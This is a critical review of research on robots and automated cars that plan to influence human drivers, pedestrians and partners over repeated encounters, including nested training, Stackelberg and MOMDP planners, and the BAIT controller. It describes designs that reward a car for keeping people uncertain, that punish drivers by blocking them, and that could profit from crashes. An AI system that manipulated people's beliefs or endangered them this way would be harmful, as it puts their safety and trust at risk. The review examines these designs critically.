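Learning by trial and error takes thousands of encounters, and few people would tolerate an unskilled robot for that long. Robots can instead learn from simulated partners or from recordings. Sagheb and colleagues cite Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), who used a fixed dataset to learn a space of human strategies for collaborative games. They used offline reinforcement learning, which improves a policy from stored experience without trying new actions.

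Such a policy can be better than any of the recorded players. Suppose that in one recording, leaving a plate on the counter makes a partner start cooking, and in another, a team scores well once that partner is cooking. The learner can combine these and leave a plate on the counter to get the partner cooking, even if no recorded player ever did this on purpose. But it can learn only about reactions that appear in the data. Recordings of people who have never met the robot cannot show how they will treat it after two months. Sagheb and colleagues include this work in their criticism.

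### Why agents that learn together fail with strangers

Two learning agents could also train with each other, so that each has a partner that adapts, but they tend to invent private conventions. Suppose two simulated cooks must make a salad together without talking, and one happens to step left before fetching tomatoes. If the other learns to fetch carrots whenever it sees that step, both are rewarded and the habit becomes fixed. Another pair may come to use the same step for lettuce. The reward doesn't favour signals that an outsider would understand, so a cook from one pair will fail with a cook from the other.

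*Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) proposes a way around this. The researchers used a version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, in which a team has to make one of three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each player's side of the kitchen.

The researchers first write simple scripted cooks, each of which always makes one particular salad. They then train a second set of cooks against the scripted ones, without indicating which script they face. These cooks learn to wait, see which ingredient the other picks up and follow. Finally, the researchers freeze the waiting cooks and train the robot against them. These partners adapt to whatever the robot does, so the robot learns that it can choose a salad and they will follow. A frozen partner can react during a game, but its habits don't change from one game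 to the next, so the two can't develop conventions that work only between them.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method in full and gives a proof that no private code can emerge at any stage. The proof relies heavily on its definitions. It defines a private code as a way of playing that works only with partners who share it, and assumes that the scripted cooks have none, so an agent that plays as well as possible with them cannot be using one. The proof also assumes that a single policy can be a best response to every partner in the set. That can be only approximately true when speed matters, because a cook who has to wait to find out what its partner is making will be slower than one who already knows.

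In the experiments, cooks that had learned together succeeded in every game with their own training partners but in only 18.75% of games with strangers. Some pairs of strangers failed even though both cooks had learned to make the same salad. With nested training, success dropped by 4.9 to 27.7 percentage points when the partner was a stranger.

The researchers also trained five existing methods, including LILI, in the same nested way. The table shows the share of games each method completed with adaptive simulated partners that were not used in its training.

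| Method | Trained only with scripted cooks | Nested training |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| Biswas and colleagues' own network | 63% | 82% |

Every method improved, so the training matters more than the design of the network. Each method faced partners built with its own kind of network, which makes comparisons across a row fairer than those down a column. The partners had also learned in the same way as the robot's practice partners, which favours nested training. The shorter conference version reported 90% for nested training, 57.5% for the next best method and no completed games for LIAM, so the exact figures depend a good deal on the set-up.

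After nested training, the robot usually led, committing to a salad before its partner in about 80% of games. When it led, the partner adopted its choice 84% of the time. In a harder version, with six recipes and partners who could make only some of them, the robot picked up one ingredient and held it to see what the partner did. If the partner couldn't use it, the robot switched to a different kind of recipe in 61% of games. It succeeded in only 21% of the games in which it switched and in none of the others.

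Twenty-five people then played two rounds of five games with the nested robot and two with PACE. They completed 79.6% of games with the nested robot and 52% with PACE (p = 0.024). They also felt less hurried with the nested robot and rated it as more adaptive. Their success rose over the five games of a round with the nested robot but stayed flat with PACE (p = 0.008). The researchers attribute the rise to the robot adapting to the person, but the robot had learned to go first, so people may instead have learned that following it worked.

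## Why a robot's influence fades over repeated encounters

In the cooking games, the person and the robot both wanted a salad, so anything she learned about the robot helped them both. When their aims conflict, what a person learns in one encounter can help her resist the robot in the next. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly drivers learn to resist.

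### Thirty-six drives beside the same car

Participants drove a simulated car that shared the road with an automated one. They met it 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. They scored points for progress and lost points for crashing, and the screen showed their score throughout. Ten people drove in a laboratory with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, where they watched an animation of the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass.

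The automated car had the reward described earlier, for slowing the driver down without a crash, and it planned with a Stackelberg model:

$$\mathbf{a}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}_R} R_R\big(\mathbf{a}_R,\, \mathbf{a}_H^*(\mathbf{a}_R)\big), \qquad \mathbf{a}_H^*(\mathbf{a}_R) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}_H} R_H(\mathbf{a}_R, \mathbf{a}_H)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_R$ and $\mathbf{a}_H$ are the sequences of actions that the robot and the person take in one encounter, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ are their total rewards. For each plan it could follow, the car works out which reply would give the driver the highest reward, then picks the plan that gives the car the highest reward given that reply. It repeats this calculation from scratch in each encounter.

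The model predicts that the driver will back off because a crash took 100 points from her score and only ten from the car's reward. Suppose, as before, that for four moments she travels at speed 3 if she pushes ahead and at speed 1 if she yields. Pushing ahead earns her 12 points and yielding earns 4, so she should yield whenever she thinks the chance of a crash is above 8%.

At first, the car slowed people down, but by the last encounter online participants chose to pass it significantly more often than in the first (p < 0.001). This was true on the highway and at the intersection, but the change at the roundabout was not significant (p = 0.248). They had rarely yielded there, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so the car had little influence there to begin with.

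The laboratory drivers got significantly further along the road in their last encounter than in their first in all three settings, most clearly at the roundabout (p < 0.001). The distance and yielding results don't necessarily conflict, because distance is a finer measure than a choice between yielding and passing. A driver who has never yielded can still learn to get past the car sooner.

### Growing skill or growing resistance

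People usually get better at a driving game with practice, and a better driver covers more road whatever the other car does. To rule out this effect, the researchers had the laboratory participants practise in every setting, with no automated car present, until they consistently reached expert-level scores, before starting the 36 recorded encounters. Driving skill hardly mattered for online participants, who only had to pick an option from a menu.

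The practice drives let people get used to the steering and pedals, but the road was empty, so they couldn't practise getting round another car. People may also have grown bolder once they noticed that a crash only took points off their score. The experiment had no group that drove the same 36 encounters beside a passive car, which would have provided a baseline for both effects.

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, a later paper that shares several authors with the 2022 study, helps with this problem. In its experiment, 30 people drove through 20 merges with each of three automated cars. One car merged in a way that was easy to read and signalled that it would give way. Drivers got further along the road against this car than against the other two, and their progress increased over the 20 merges. Because each person drove against all three cars, in an order that varied between people,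 general skill and boldness can't account for the difference between the cars.

It is less clear what the drivers learned. The Stackelberg model assumes that the driver already knows the car's plan when she chooses her response, so a driver who learned to anticipate the car should have come to behave more as the model predicts. The car could still lose influence in at least two ways. Drivers may have been more cautious at the start than the model predicted, because they didn't know what the car would do, and then lost this extra caution. Or they may have stopped responding to the car and begun to act first, leaving the car to avoid a crash. Comparing the model's predictions with what drivers did in their first and last encounters would help separate these explanations.

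Both would follow from a change of belief alone. A driver who puts the chance of a crash at 20% on her first encounter expects pushing ahead to earn 12 − 20 = −8 points, so she yields and earns 4. If she puts the chance at 5% after several harmless encounters, she expects pushing ahead to earn 12 − 5 = 7 points, so she stops yielding even though she wants the same things as before.

### A strategy and a rule for choosing it

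The 2025 planner of Sagheb and colleagues treats the driver's strategy $z$ and response rule $\phi$ as hidden quantities. Three equations set out how she acts and how both quantities change:

$$a^H_t = \pi_H(s_t, z_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = g_s(s_t, a^R_t, a^H_t, z_t, \phi_t), \qquad \phi_{t+1} = g_l(s_t, a^R_t, a^H_t, \phi_t)$$

The first equation gives her action in situation $s$. The function $g_s$ gives her next strategy and $g_l$ changes the rule itself, both based on what she and the robot have done. The letter $t$ can count either moments or encounters.

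On her first morning, the commuter's rule might be to yield if the car noses over and hold her speed otherwise. The car noses over, and $g_s$ makes "yield" her strategy. For some weeks $g_l$ doesn't change the rule. Then, after many merges, $g_l$ changes it to holding her speed if the car noses over, so the same movement now produces the opposite response. The equations don't require $\phi$ to change slowly. The designer makes it slow by choosing a $g_l$ that alters the rule only rarely or only a little at a time.

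The designer also chooses what $\phi$ contains. Sagheb and colleagues mention that it could be a list of rules or the weights of a neural network. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust*, it is a single number between 0 and 1 that stands for how the driver sees the car, from assertive to defensive.

The robot combines all three quantities into one state, $x = (s, z, \phi)$. It controls only its own actions, but these move the cars, shift the person's strategy and, over time, alter her rule. Engineers call such a system underactuated because it has fewer controls than quantities to control. A crane with a swinging load is also underactuated, since the operator can steer the load only by moving the crane.

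$\phi$ is the harder of the two hidden quantities in this MOMDP to estimate, because the rule affects the person's actions only through her strategy. The robot learns about it mainly by seeing which strategies she adopts after which events. One refusal to yield could mean that she is in a hurry today or that she has changed her rule for good. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust* therefore also uses the car's own recent behavior as evidence. If the car has lately merged aggressively, the planner infers that the driver no longer expects it to give way.

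Although the reward doesn't include $\phi$, the planner can now count the merges it will lose next week against the one it gains today.

### How the earlier methods follow from the model

Sagheb and colleagues call their model unified because earlier methods follow from it once a designer makes certain simplifications.

To get the Stackelberg model, the designer leaves out $\phi$ and sets $z$ equal to the robot's own plan. The person's "strategy" is then a correct prediction of what the robot is about to do. The robot knows its own plan, so nothing in the state is hidden from it and it has no belief to revise. The MOMDP becomes a Markov decision process, the same kind of planning problem with everything visible. The robot looks for the plan that maximizes its reward, given that the person will make her best reply. This is the same calculation the car made in the fading experiment.

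Latent-strategy methods such as LILI assume that a person's response rule stays constant, so that $\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t$. The robot can still change what a person does next, as when LILI drew the striker's shots to one side, but the same move is assumed to always have the same effect. In the example that Xie and colleagues use to explain LILI, a driver behind an automated car either follows it or tries to pass. If the car learns that slowing down gently keeps her behind it, it will predict that this works as well on the hundredth day as on the second.

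The other simplification is that the robot plans as if it will learn everything hidden from it at the next step. It then has no reason to act in order to gain information, which can be a serious mistake. In the commuter example, ignoring the chance of a collision except when a merge fails, the car loses 4 points if it merges and she yields, 13 if it merges and she refuses, and 12 if it stays out of her lane. If there is a 10% chance that she always yields and a 90% chance that she never does, merging loses 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 13 = 12.1 points on average, slightly more than staying out. A car that expects to learn her type tomorrow whatever it does will stay out today. It will reason the same way tomorrow, so it will never merge and never learn her type.

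The full MOMDP planner would try the merge. Trying loses an extra 0.1 points on average today, but it has a 10% chance of revealing that the driver yields, which would save 8 points in every later encounter. With ten encounters to come, the expected saving is 0.1 × 8 × 10 = 8 points.

| Method | What *z* stands for | What happens to *φ* | Does the robot act to gain information? |
|---|---|---|---|
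| Stackelberg model | The robot's own plan, which the person is assumed to know | Left out | No, because nothing is hidden |
| Latent-strategy methods | The person's current strategy, estimated from records | Held constant | No |
| Unified model | The person's current strategy, with a probability for each possibility | Changes with what the robot does | Yes |

Nikolaidis and colleagues' adaptability model also fits this scheme, with α as a $\phi$ that never changes, though the robot in their model does act to gain information.

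Sagheb and colleagues conclude that both kinds of earlier method lose influence because they ignore changes in $\phi$. Their experiment with people supports this only for the Stackelberg model, since it tested no other. The evidence for the latent-strategy methods comes from simulated people.

### A driver who counts merges

The simulated driver in the 2025 paper shows what is lost by ignoring $\phi$. She wants to get as far as she can along the highway without crashing. At first, she plays second in the Stackelberg game, waiting to see what the automated car does before she responds. If the car has merged in front of her in more than three of the last six encounters, she starts to play first, committing to her own course and expecting the car to get out of the way. After a crash, she goes back to playing second.

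Leaving crashes aside, a car that merges at every one of 100 encounters with her succeeds only four times. After the fourth merge, she has seen more than three merges in the last six encounters, so she turns aggressive, and only a crash would make her yield again. A car that merges every other time succeeds 50 times, because she never sees more than three merges in any six encounters and so keeps yielding.

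| The car's plan | Successful merges in 100 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Never merges | 0 | 1,200 |
| Merges every time | 4 | 1,168 |
| Merges every other time | 50 | 800 |

The car is assumed to lose 4 points in an encounter where she yields and 12 in any other. In a single encounter, merging looks better than staying out because it loses 4 points instead of 12, so a planner that treats every encounter as the first will merge every time. The better plan passes up half the chances to merge so that she keeps yielding in the other half.

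The best plan also depends on when the encounters end. A car that merges in every odd-numbered encounter up to the 99th can also merge in the hundredth, for a total of 51 merges. This breaks her limit, but she has no later encounter in which to resist. A planner that predicts its encounters with someone will soon end gains no reward for leaving that person well disposed towards the next automated car.

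The car would struggle to learn her rule from her alone, because it can discover that the limit is three merges in six only by exceeding it, and by then she has stopped yielding. It would have to learn the limit from other drivers or start with a model that already contains it.

The car's reward could also encourage crashes, because the driver becomes willing to yield again after one. The car loses 10 points in a crash but saves 8 points each time she then lets it merge, so a crash that led to two more successful merges would increase its total reward. Only the driver's score includes the larger penalty that people would put on a crash.

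Sagheb and colleagues ran the simulation for 100 encounters with crashes included. The unified planner models whether the driver is playing first or second, and it approximates a solution by sampling possible futures because an exact one isn't feasible. By the end, the driver had covered less road, the cars had collided less often, and the automated car had earned a higher average reward than with the Stackelberg planner (p < 0.001 for each). In this test, the planner did not use crashes to restore the driver's caution.

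This is a fair test of whether the extra planning helps when the model is right. It is a weaker test of whether the model is right, because the planner considered two values of $\phi$, playing first and playing second, and the programmers had given the driver those same two roles.

A second set of simulations compared the unified planner with Parekh and Losey's latent-strategy method in three tasks, with 50 simulated people who each met the robot 100 times and changed their rules over time in response to it. In one task the robot chased someone who moved round a circle to avoid it. In another it tried to overtake a driver who changed lanes, and in the third a robot arm tried to get a person to choose the object the arm preferred. Whenever a person's rule changed, the latent-strategy method had to learn their pattern again, and its robot arm ended up cycling through all three objects. The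 unified planner influenced people significantly more often in all three tasks (p < 0.001).

Both methods had access to the person's position, which in these tasks often revealed her strategy. This made the comparison fair, but it also removed the problem the latent-strategy method was built to solve, which is working out a strategy the robot can't observe.

Cooper and colleagues' cautious car was both timid and predictable, so either quality could have invited people to take advantage of it. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust* later simulated a car that was predictable but assertive. Over repeated merges, the simulated driver covered an average of 1,963 units of road against this car, about the same as against a predictable car that gave way (1,958) and far more than against an unpredictable one (1,534). The researchers conclude that predictability matters more than whether the driver expects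 the car to give way. However, they had programmed the driver to turn aggressive whenever she had been fairly sure about the car for several steps in a row, so the result follows largely from that design. It is not yet known whether real drivers would exploit an assertive car as readily as a timid one.

### Twenty drivers and 180 encounters each

Sagheb and colleagues then tested the unified planner with 20 college-age participants, 16 of whom had played racing games. After practising for about five minutes in each setting, each participant had 30 encounters on the highway and 30 at the intersection with each of three automated cars, 180 in all. One car used the Stackelberg model, another used the same model with small random changes added to its steering and acceleration, and the third used the unified planner. All three had the reward from the fading experiment, and the order of the cars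 varied between participants.

People covered less distance with the unified planner than with either of the others, in both settings (p < 0.001). On the highway, the unified car collided with people about as often as the car with random changes (p = 0.87). At the intersection, it collided less often than either of the others (p < 0.001). The researchers suggest that people have clear expectations about who goes first at an intersection, whereas on the highway drivers could repeatedly weave between lanes to get past.

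After each car, participants rated how far they agreed that its response was predictable and that they had changed their own inputs because of it. They found the unified car harder to predict than the other two, including the one with random changes to its steering, and felt they had to change their inputs more often with it. The random changes evidently did little to hide what a car would do. Sagheb and colleagues read both ratings as signs of successful influence, since a driver who can't foresee what the car will do can't plan round it. In a 2022 drone study, they had already shown that people yield more consistently to a robot rewarded for keeping them uncertain.

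As in the tower-building study, the analysis treated repeated encounters with the same person as independent. Its tests of lane progress, reward and collisions each have 599 degrees of freedom, as if the 600 encounters in a setting (30 for each of 20 drivers) came from 600 different people. If results from the same driver had a correlation of 0.3, the 600 encounters would be worth about 600 / (1 + 29 × 0.3) = 62 independent ones, and the test statistics would shrink by a factor of roughly 9.7. For lane progress, the statistic on the highway would fall from 97.7 to about 10 and remain significant, but at the intersection it would fall from 25.9 to about 2.7 and lose significance. The true correlation could be higher or lower. The ratings don't have this problem, because each person gave one answer per car.

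The tests also compare averages over all the encounters, which show that the unified car slowed people more overall. But a car that slowed people more from the start would produce the same result even if its influence faded just as fast. The claim that the unified car's influence lasted is based on plots of lane progress and examples of the cars' paths, such as the unified car still crossing the intersection ahead of the driver after 30 encounters. A direct test would check whether the difference in how much the cars slowed people grew from one encounter to the next.

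The encounters followed one another without a pause, and the paper mentions no gap of days between them. Someone who sees 30 merges in a row can easily spot a pattern and try out responses to it. A commuter who meets a car at the same on-ramp every morning has a day to forget each merge and may take weeks to notice the same pattern, but she also has months to turn her response into a habit. The experiment can't show whether influence on a real road would fade more slowly, or whether the unified planner could still prevent the fading after a year.

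### What the car was rewarded for

The rewards in all of these driving experiments make the robot car and the human driver near-opponents. The driver scores points for covering road, the car loses points when she does, and their only shared aim is to avoid crashing. She can use whatever she learns about the car to go faster, which nearly always hurts the car, so we should expect the car's influence to fade.

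Influence may last longer when the person's and the robot's goals overlap more. People who adopted the robot's way of carrying the table early on, for example, kept to it through all four trials. Four trials is a short time, but the contrast suggests that fading depends on how much the two rewards conflict as well as on how long people have known the robot. Most merging falls between the two cases, because both drivers want to avoid a crash and keep traffic moving, and they disagree only about who goes first. A car rewarded for merging smoothly, and not for holding other people back, might lose much less of its influence.

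A real road also has more people on it than the model does. Sagheb and colleagues tested one robot with one person at a time, and they consider one robot influencing several people an open problem. Each extra person adds another $z$ and $\phi$ to the state. If every driver had two possible strategies and two possible rules, a robot would have to weigh four combinations for one driver and 1,024 for five. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust* criticises the unified model for relying on solvers that slow down badly as the problem grows. The paper's own planner forecasts from the average of its belief and ignores the spread, so it can choose an action in about a tenth of a second, though also with one driver at a time.

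The same person may also meet several automated cars. Suppose the simulated driver who counts merges meets two cars on alternate days, and each car merges in front of her every other time it meets her. Each car is following the plan that worked 50 times out of 100. But she sees merges on days one, two, five and six, which is four days out of six, so on the seventh day she refuses to yield to either car.

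## Keeping influence by being hard to predict, and what it costs people

Drivers stop yielding to an automated car once they can predict what it will do, so a designer who wants the car to keep its influence can try to make it harder to predict. Sagheb and colleagues proposed three ways of doing this in 2022. The simplest adds random noise to the car's steering and acceleration, within limits meant to prevent crashes. The second rewards the car for following paths unlike those it has taken before. The third rewards it for leaving people unsure of its goal, and the researchers went on to test this method with people.

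### A reward for leaving people unsure

The reward uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If someone thinks that one of two things is true with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, the entropy of her belief is

$$\mathcal{H} = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If a person thinks a robot is equally likely to be considerate or inconsiderate, the entropy of her belief is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, the highest possible value. If she is 90% sure it is considerate, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits. If she is certain, the entropy is 0.

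The robot's total reward for encounter $i$ becomes

$$\sum_{t} r_R(s_t, a^R_t, a^H_t) + \lambda\,\mathcal{H}(b^{i+1})$$

The first part is the ordinary reward, and $b^{i+1}$ is what the person will believe about the robot's aims at the next encounter. The designer chooses $\lambda$, the weight on her uncertainty. The robot predicts her belief by assuming that she multiplies the old probability of each possible aim by $e$ raised to the reward the robot would have earned under that aim, then rescales the results to sum to one.

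Suppose a considerate robot gains 2 points by giving way and loses 2 by pushing through, while an inconsiderate one gains or loses nothing either way. Someone who starts out undecided will be 88% sure that the robot is considerate after it gives way once, and 98% sure after it gives way twice. If it pushes through the second time instead, she is back at 50%. The entropy of her belief is 0.13 bits if the robot gives way again and 1 bit if it pushes through. If $\lambda$ is 2, pushing through earns a bonus 2 × 0.87 = 1.74 points larger than giving way does, so the robot will push through unless doing so loses it more than that in other ways.

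Random noise doesn't have this effect, because a slight wobble in a car's steering is no clue to whether the car will yield. The 20 drivers in the later experiment found the car with added noise easier to predict than the one using the unified planner.

Sagheb and colleagues first tested the methods on five kinds of simulated driver. The entropy reward slowed all five more than the Stackelberg planner or noise did. Two of the five imitated participants from the fading experiment, who had encountered only the predictable car, so those two simulations are weak evidence of how a person would respond to an unpredictable one.

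### The drone study

Eleven people then shared a room with a drone. They walked back and forth to fetch blocks for a tower, and each time someone set off, the drone flew across their path. It earned points for moving forward quickly and lost ten points for a collision. Each person encountered each of two versions of the drone 25 times. The version with the Stackelberg planner always backed away when someone came within a fixed distance. The version with the entropy reward switched at random between backing away early and backing away late.

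The unpredictable drone spent less time in reverse (p < 0.001). The test treats encounters with the same person as independent. Its 327 degrees of freedom also imply 328 pairs, but 11 people with 25 encounters each make only 275. The difference is large enough that it would probably remain significant in a stricter analysis.

The study is much weaker evidence that the predictable drone lost influence. The drone reversed for longer in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, as it would if people had learned when it backs off, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). That p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only a change in the predicted direction. The published statistic, 1.45 with ten degrees of freedom, gives p ≈ 0.18 in the more usual two-sided test.

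The unpredictable drone's boldness could also explain the main result. On some crossings, it held its course for longer than the other drone ever did, so people may have learned that it was pushier. Adding a third drone that always backed away late would have tested this.

In 2025, Sagheb and colleagues derived the same reward from their unified model. They used $\phi$ for the person's estimate of what the robot wants, and had the robot plan as if it would learn everything hidden from it two steps later. They reported the same results from the same 11 people, so the later paper adds a rationale for the reward but no new evidence from the drone. The rationale also has a gap, because the robot gets the bonus whenever the person is unsure, even if her uncertainty doesn't make her yield.

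It is unclear how long people can stay unsure whether a drone cares about collisions, since a drone that does care will keep avoiding them. Suppose a careless drone would hit a person who refuses to yield one time in ten, and a careful one never would. If she starts out thinking the two equally likely and refuses 25 times without a collision, she should put the chance that the drone is careless at about 7%. Someone who always steps back never gets this evidence, so the drone may keep its influence over timid people long after it has lost it over bold ones.

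### Weighing influence against trust

People usually trust a machine less when they can't anticipate it. The controller in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* therefore gives designers a setting, β, that runs from 0 (trust) to 1 (influence). The car has to track what the driver thinks to use this setting.

It does this with a particle filter, which represents a belief as a set of guesses and gives more weight to those that best explain what has happened. The filter has two layers. The upper one holds 20 guesses about $\phi$, which here is the driver's view of the car, from 0 for assertive to 1 for defensive. Each has its own 50 guesses about $z$, which here is how much she currently cares about getting ahead compared with avoiding a collision.

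At every step the filter does two things:

1. It moves the guesses. Each guess about $\phi$ drifts a little (one at 0.5 typically moves by about 0.07) and has a 2% chance of jumping to a random value, which lets the filter recover from a mistake. Each guess about $z$ moves halfway towards the strategy that its guess about $\phi$ implies, so if the driver thinks the car is defensive, the filter expects her to push ahead.
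2. It changes the weights. The driver's last five actions determine which guesses about $z$ gain weight. Guesses about $\phi$ gain or lose weight through the same actions, and also through how boldly the car has been merging, though the filter uses that second clue only when the car is ahead of her and within 25 metres.

The planner then samples 100 possible sequences of moves, each five steps long, and predicts what the driver would do and believe after each. It looks for a low cost, which in slightly simplified form is

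$$C = \beta\left[0.8(1-\mathcal{H})^2 + 0.2\,\phi^2\right] + (1-\beta)\left[0.9\,\mathcal{H}^2 + 0.1(1-\phi)^2\right]$$

Treating $\phi$ as the probability the driver gives to the car yielding, the two halves of the formula work out as follows:

| Driver's belief that the car will yield | Entropy (bits) | Cost when β = 1 (influence) | Cost when β = 0 (trust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
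| 50% | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The car does best under the influence setting when the driver has no idea what it will do, and under the trust setting when she is sure it will yield. "Trust" in the formula means only that she can predict the car, so the researchers had to ask drivers whether they actually trusted it.

Neither setting can override a limit on risk. For each sequence of moves, the planner estimates the average task cost, which covers collisions and failed merges, and adds one standard deviation. If the sum exceeds 2.5, it effectively discards the sequence. A plan with an average of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 passes, while one with 1.5 and 1.2 fails despite its lower average. The rule is strict but does not guarantee safety. If costs followed a bell curve, the cost of a plan that only just passed would still exceed the limit about one time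 in six. The estimates also depend on the planner's model of the driver, so they will be wrong if uncertainty makes her reckless.

The researchers tested only the two extremes of β and a car that switched between them. This car switched to the influence setting if fewer than three of its last five merges had succeeded, or if it estimated $\phi$ at more than 0.7. It went back to the trust setting when neither was true.

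### A simulated driver who fears the unknown

In simulation, the influence setting limited the driver to 1,534 units of road, compared with 1,958 under the trust setting. But the researchers had programmed the simulated driver to become cautious when the entropy of her belief about whether the car would yield rose above 0.75 bits, which means she put the chance between about 21% and 79%. The influence setting steers her belief towards the middle of that range, so the simulation's design nearly guaranteed its success.

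The assertive but predictable car did no better than the trust setting (1,963 units), largely because the program also made the simulated driver aggressive whenever she stayed sure of anything. However, a real driver who is certain that a car won't give way has a good reason to let it in.

The researchers based the cautious rule on earlier work by Sagheb and colleagues, in which people yielded more to robots they could not predict. Other evidence is more mixed. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), every driver who noticed that automated cars behaved differently from human drivers also changed their own driving, but only about half became more cautious. Several of these drivers found the cars aggressive, which is not the same as being unsure what the cars would do. Still, a planner that assumes drivers will be cautious could be badly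 wrong about the other half.

### What drivers thought of the cars

The 30 people who drove against the three versions of the *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust* car are better evidence than the simulation. The switching car held them back significantly more than the trust setting did (p < 0.01), and about as much as the influence setting (p = 0.81). They also rated each car on a seven-point scale, with these median ratings:

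| Statement | Trust setting | Switching | Influence setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| I felt comfortable driving alongside it | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| It made me feel tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The researchers conclude that switching preserves trust, and it did preserve more than the influence setting (p = 0.013). Since the two cars held drivers back about equally, a designer set on influence has little reason to choose the influence setting. But the typical driver rated the switching car 3, below the middle of the scale, and so leaned towards disagreeing that it would behave safely. People felt nearly as tense around it as they could have felt comfortable around the trusted one, and found it harder to anticipate (4 against 6, p = 0.003).

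The researchers also ran the switching controller on a small electric vehicle that merged repeatedly in front of a human-driven vehicle. It completed its merges over ten encounters, and the driver consistently yielded. The test shows only that the controller runs fast enough on real hardware, because the researchers did not compare it with another controller and used precise satellite positioning, which removed any doubt about where the vehicles were.

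### Punishing people who push in

Cooper and colleagues had a different answer for drivers who exploit a cautious car. In repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who breaks it, a result that game theorists call the folk theorem. Unlimited punishment could include crashing into the other car, so the researchers proposed a "Stackelberg punishment":

$$\max_{\pi_R} V_R\big(\pi_R, M(\pi_R)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_H\big(\pi_R, M(\pi_R)\big) \le \theta$$

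Here $M(\pi_R)$ is the person's best response to the robot's policy, and $V_R$ and $V_H$ are the expected rewards of the robot and the person. The robot maximizes its own expected reward while keeping the person's at or below $\theta$.

At the one-lane bridge, the researchers set $\theta$ to 2 cents out of a possible 13. The car drove onto the bridge and blocked it for 18 seconds. With no cap on the person's earnings, the car's best plan was to go first every time, regardless of who had the right of way. The harshest punishment would have been to block the bridge permanently.

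In the simplified game the car used for planning, a person earned 12 cents by crossing first, 10 by waiting for a car that crossed at full speed, and 2 when the car punished her. Pushing in therefore gained her 2 cents but lost her 8 or 10 in the next round. After one round of punishment, the car went back to cooperating unless she pushed in again.

About 15% of people in each group never pushed in. Of the 31 people who pushed in against the punishing car, 14 (45%) did it only once, while all 16 who pushed in against the cautious car did it again (p = 0.0016). One participant wrote that "anything I gained by doing that was quickly lost in the next round". People facing the punishing car were much more likely to call their own driving fair (73% against 32%), and 85% called the car's driving fair, close to the 91% for the cautious car. People judged the punishing car far more favorably than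 the influence setting, although the two experiments asked different questions.

Unlike the entropy reward, punishment deters people only if they understand the robot's rule. The researchers say that without the horn, participants didn't see why the car was reacting as it did. At the virtual bridge, the car always met the same driver, but on a real road it would have to recognise her, perhaps from her number plate, to avoid punishing somebody else. Punishing her would also hold up everyone behind her. The researchers left open how punishment would interact with a real car's safety features. Their method would also need to be much faster, since planning for a bridge with only four positions per car already required a tree of 2.6 million situations.

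### Threats that don't hide the robot's aims

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a milder threat using a model called Sequential Chicken. A vehicle and a pedestrian approach the same point, and each chooses at every turn whether to go fast or slow. If neither slows down, both incur a penalty, measured in seconds of lost time. The best strategy for each is to slow down at random, with a probability that rises as they get closer but never reaches certainty, so the pedestrian can't count on the vehicle to stop. A vehicle that sometimes comes uncomfortably close might be enough of a deterrent, so the penalty need not be a collision.

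Twenty-seven people each crossed 20 times in front of a small self-driving vehicle that moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second, so they had to take tiny steps to match its pace. A passenger could cut the vehicle's power at any time, and made three emergency stops, all for people who said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger. The model fitted people's behaviour best with a penalty of three seconds, while the vehicle's program assumed 100.

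People evidently saw little danger in a slow vehicle with a human watching over it. They slowed down roughly as the model predicts, but the experiment didn't include a vehicle that always yielded for comparison. The model also doesn't account for past encounters, so it can't show whether the threat still works after people have met the vehicle many times. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments, but this means little because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close.

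In principle, though, this kind of uncertainty could remain even if the company fully disclosed how the vehicle behaves. The company could tell everyone that its vehicle holds its course one time in ten, and a pedestrian would still not know what the vehicle was about to do. The entropy reward, by contrast, depends on people not knowing the vehicle's aims, so it would be less effective if the company explained them.

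### Accepting the loss

The remaining choice is to let people take advantage, which often delays the robot very little. In the recordings that Alhuraish and colleagues analysed, Waymo cars slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h in the two seconds after another driver cut in, compared with 1.4 km/h for human-driven cars. A car that drives 2.4 km/h below its usual 50 km/h for ten seconds loses about half a second. The researchers recommend that automated cars allow for the shorter gaps by adding at least two metres to their safety buffer. But drivers might use the extra room to cut in close, as the researchers suspect they may already do with Waymo's larger following distance.

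A blocked merge delays the car more than a cut-in does. If the commuter's refusal holds the car up for ten seconds each morning, it loses less than seven minutes over forty mornings, which hardly justifies making her nervous each time. But every car in the fleet runs the same software, and if everyone in the lane has learned to refuse, a car could have to wait at the end of the ramp until traffic thins out. Soni and Fox call this the freezing robot problem, and a company can't solve it by accepting the delay.

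The experiments don't show how much efficiency is at stake, because they mostly measure one side's losses. The drone study measured how long the drone reversed, but not how long people waited for it. In the driving experiments by Sagheb and colleagues, the car was rewarded for slowing people down, so the driver's delay counted as a gain for the robot. A fair comparison would add up the time everyone on the road loses under each approach.

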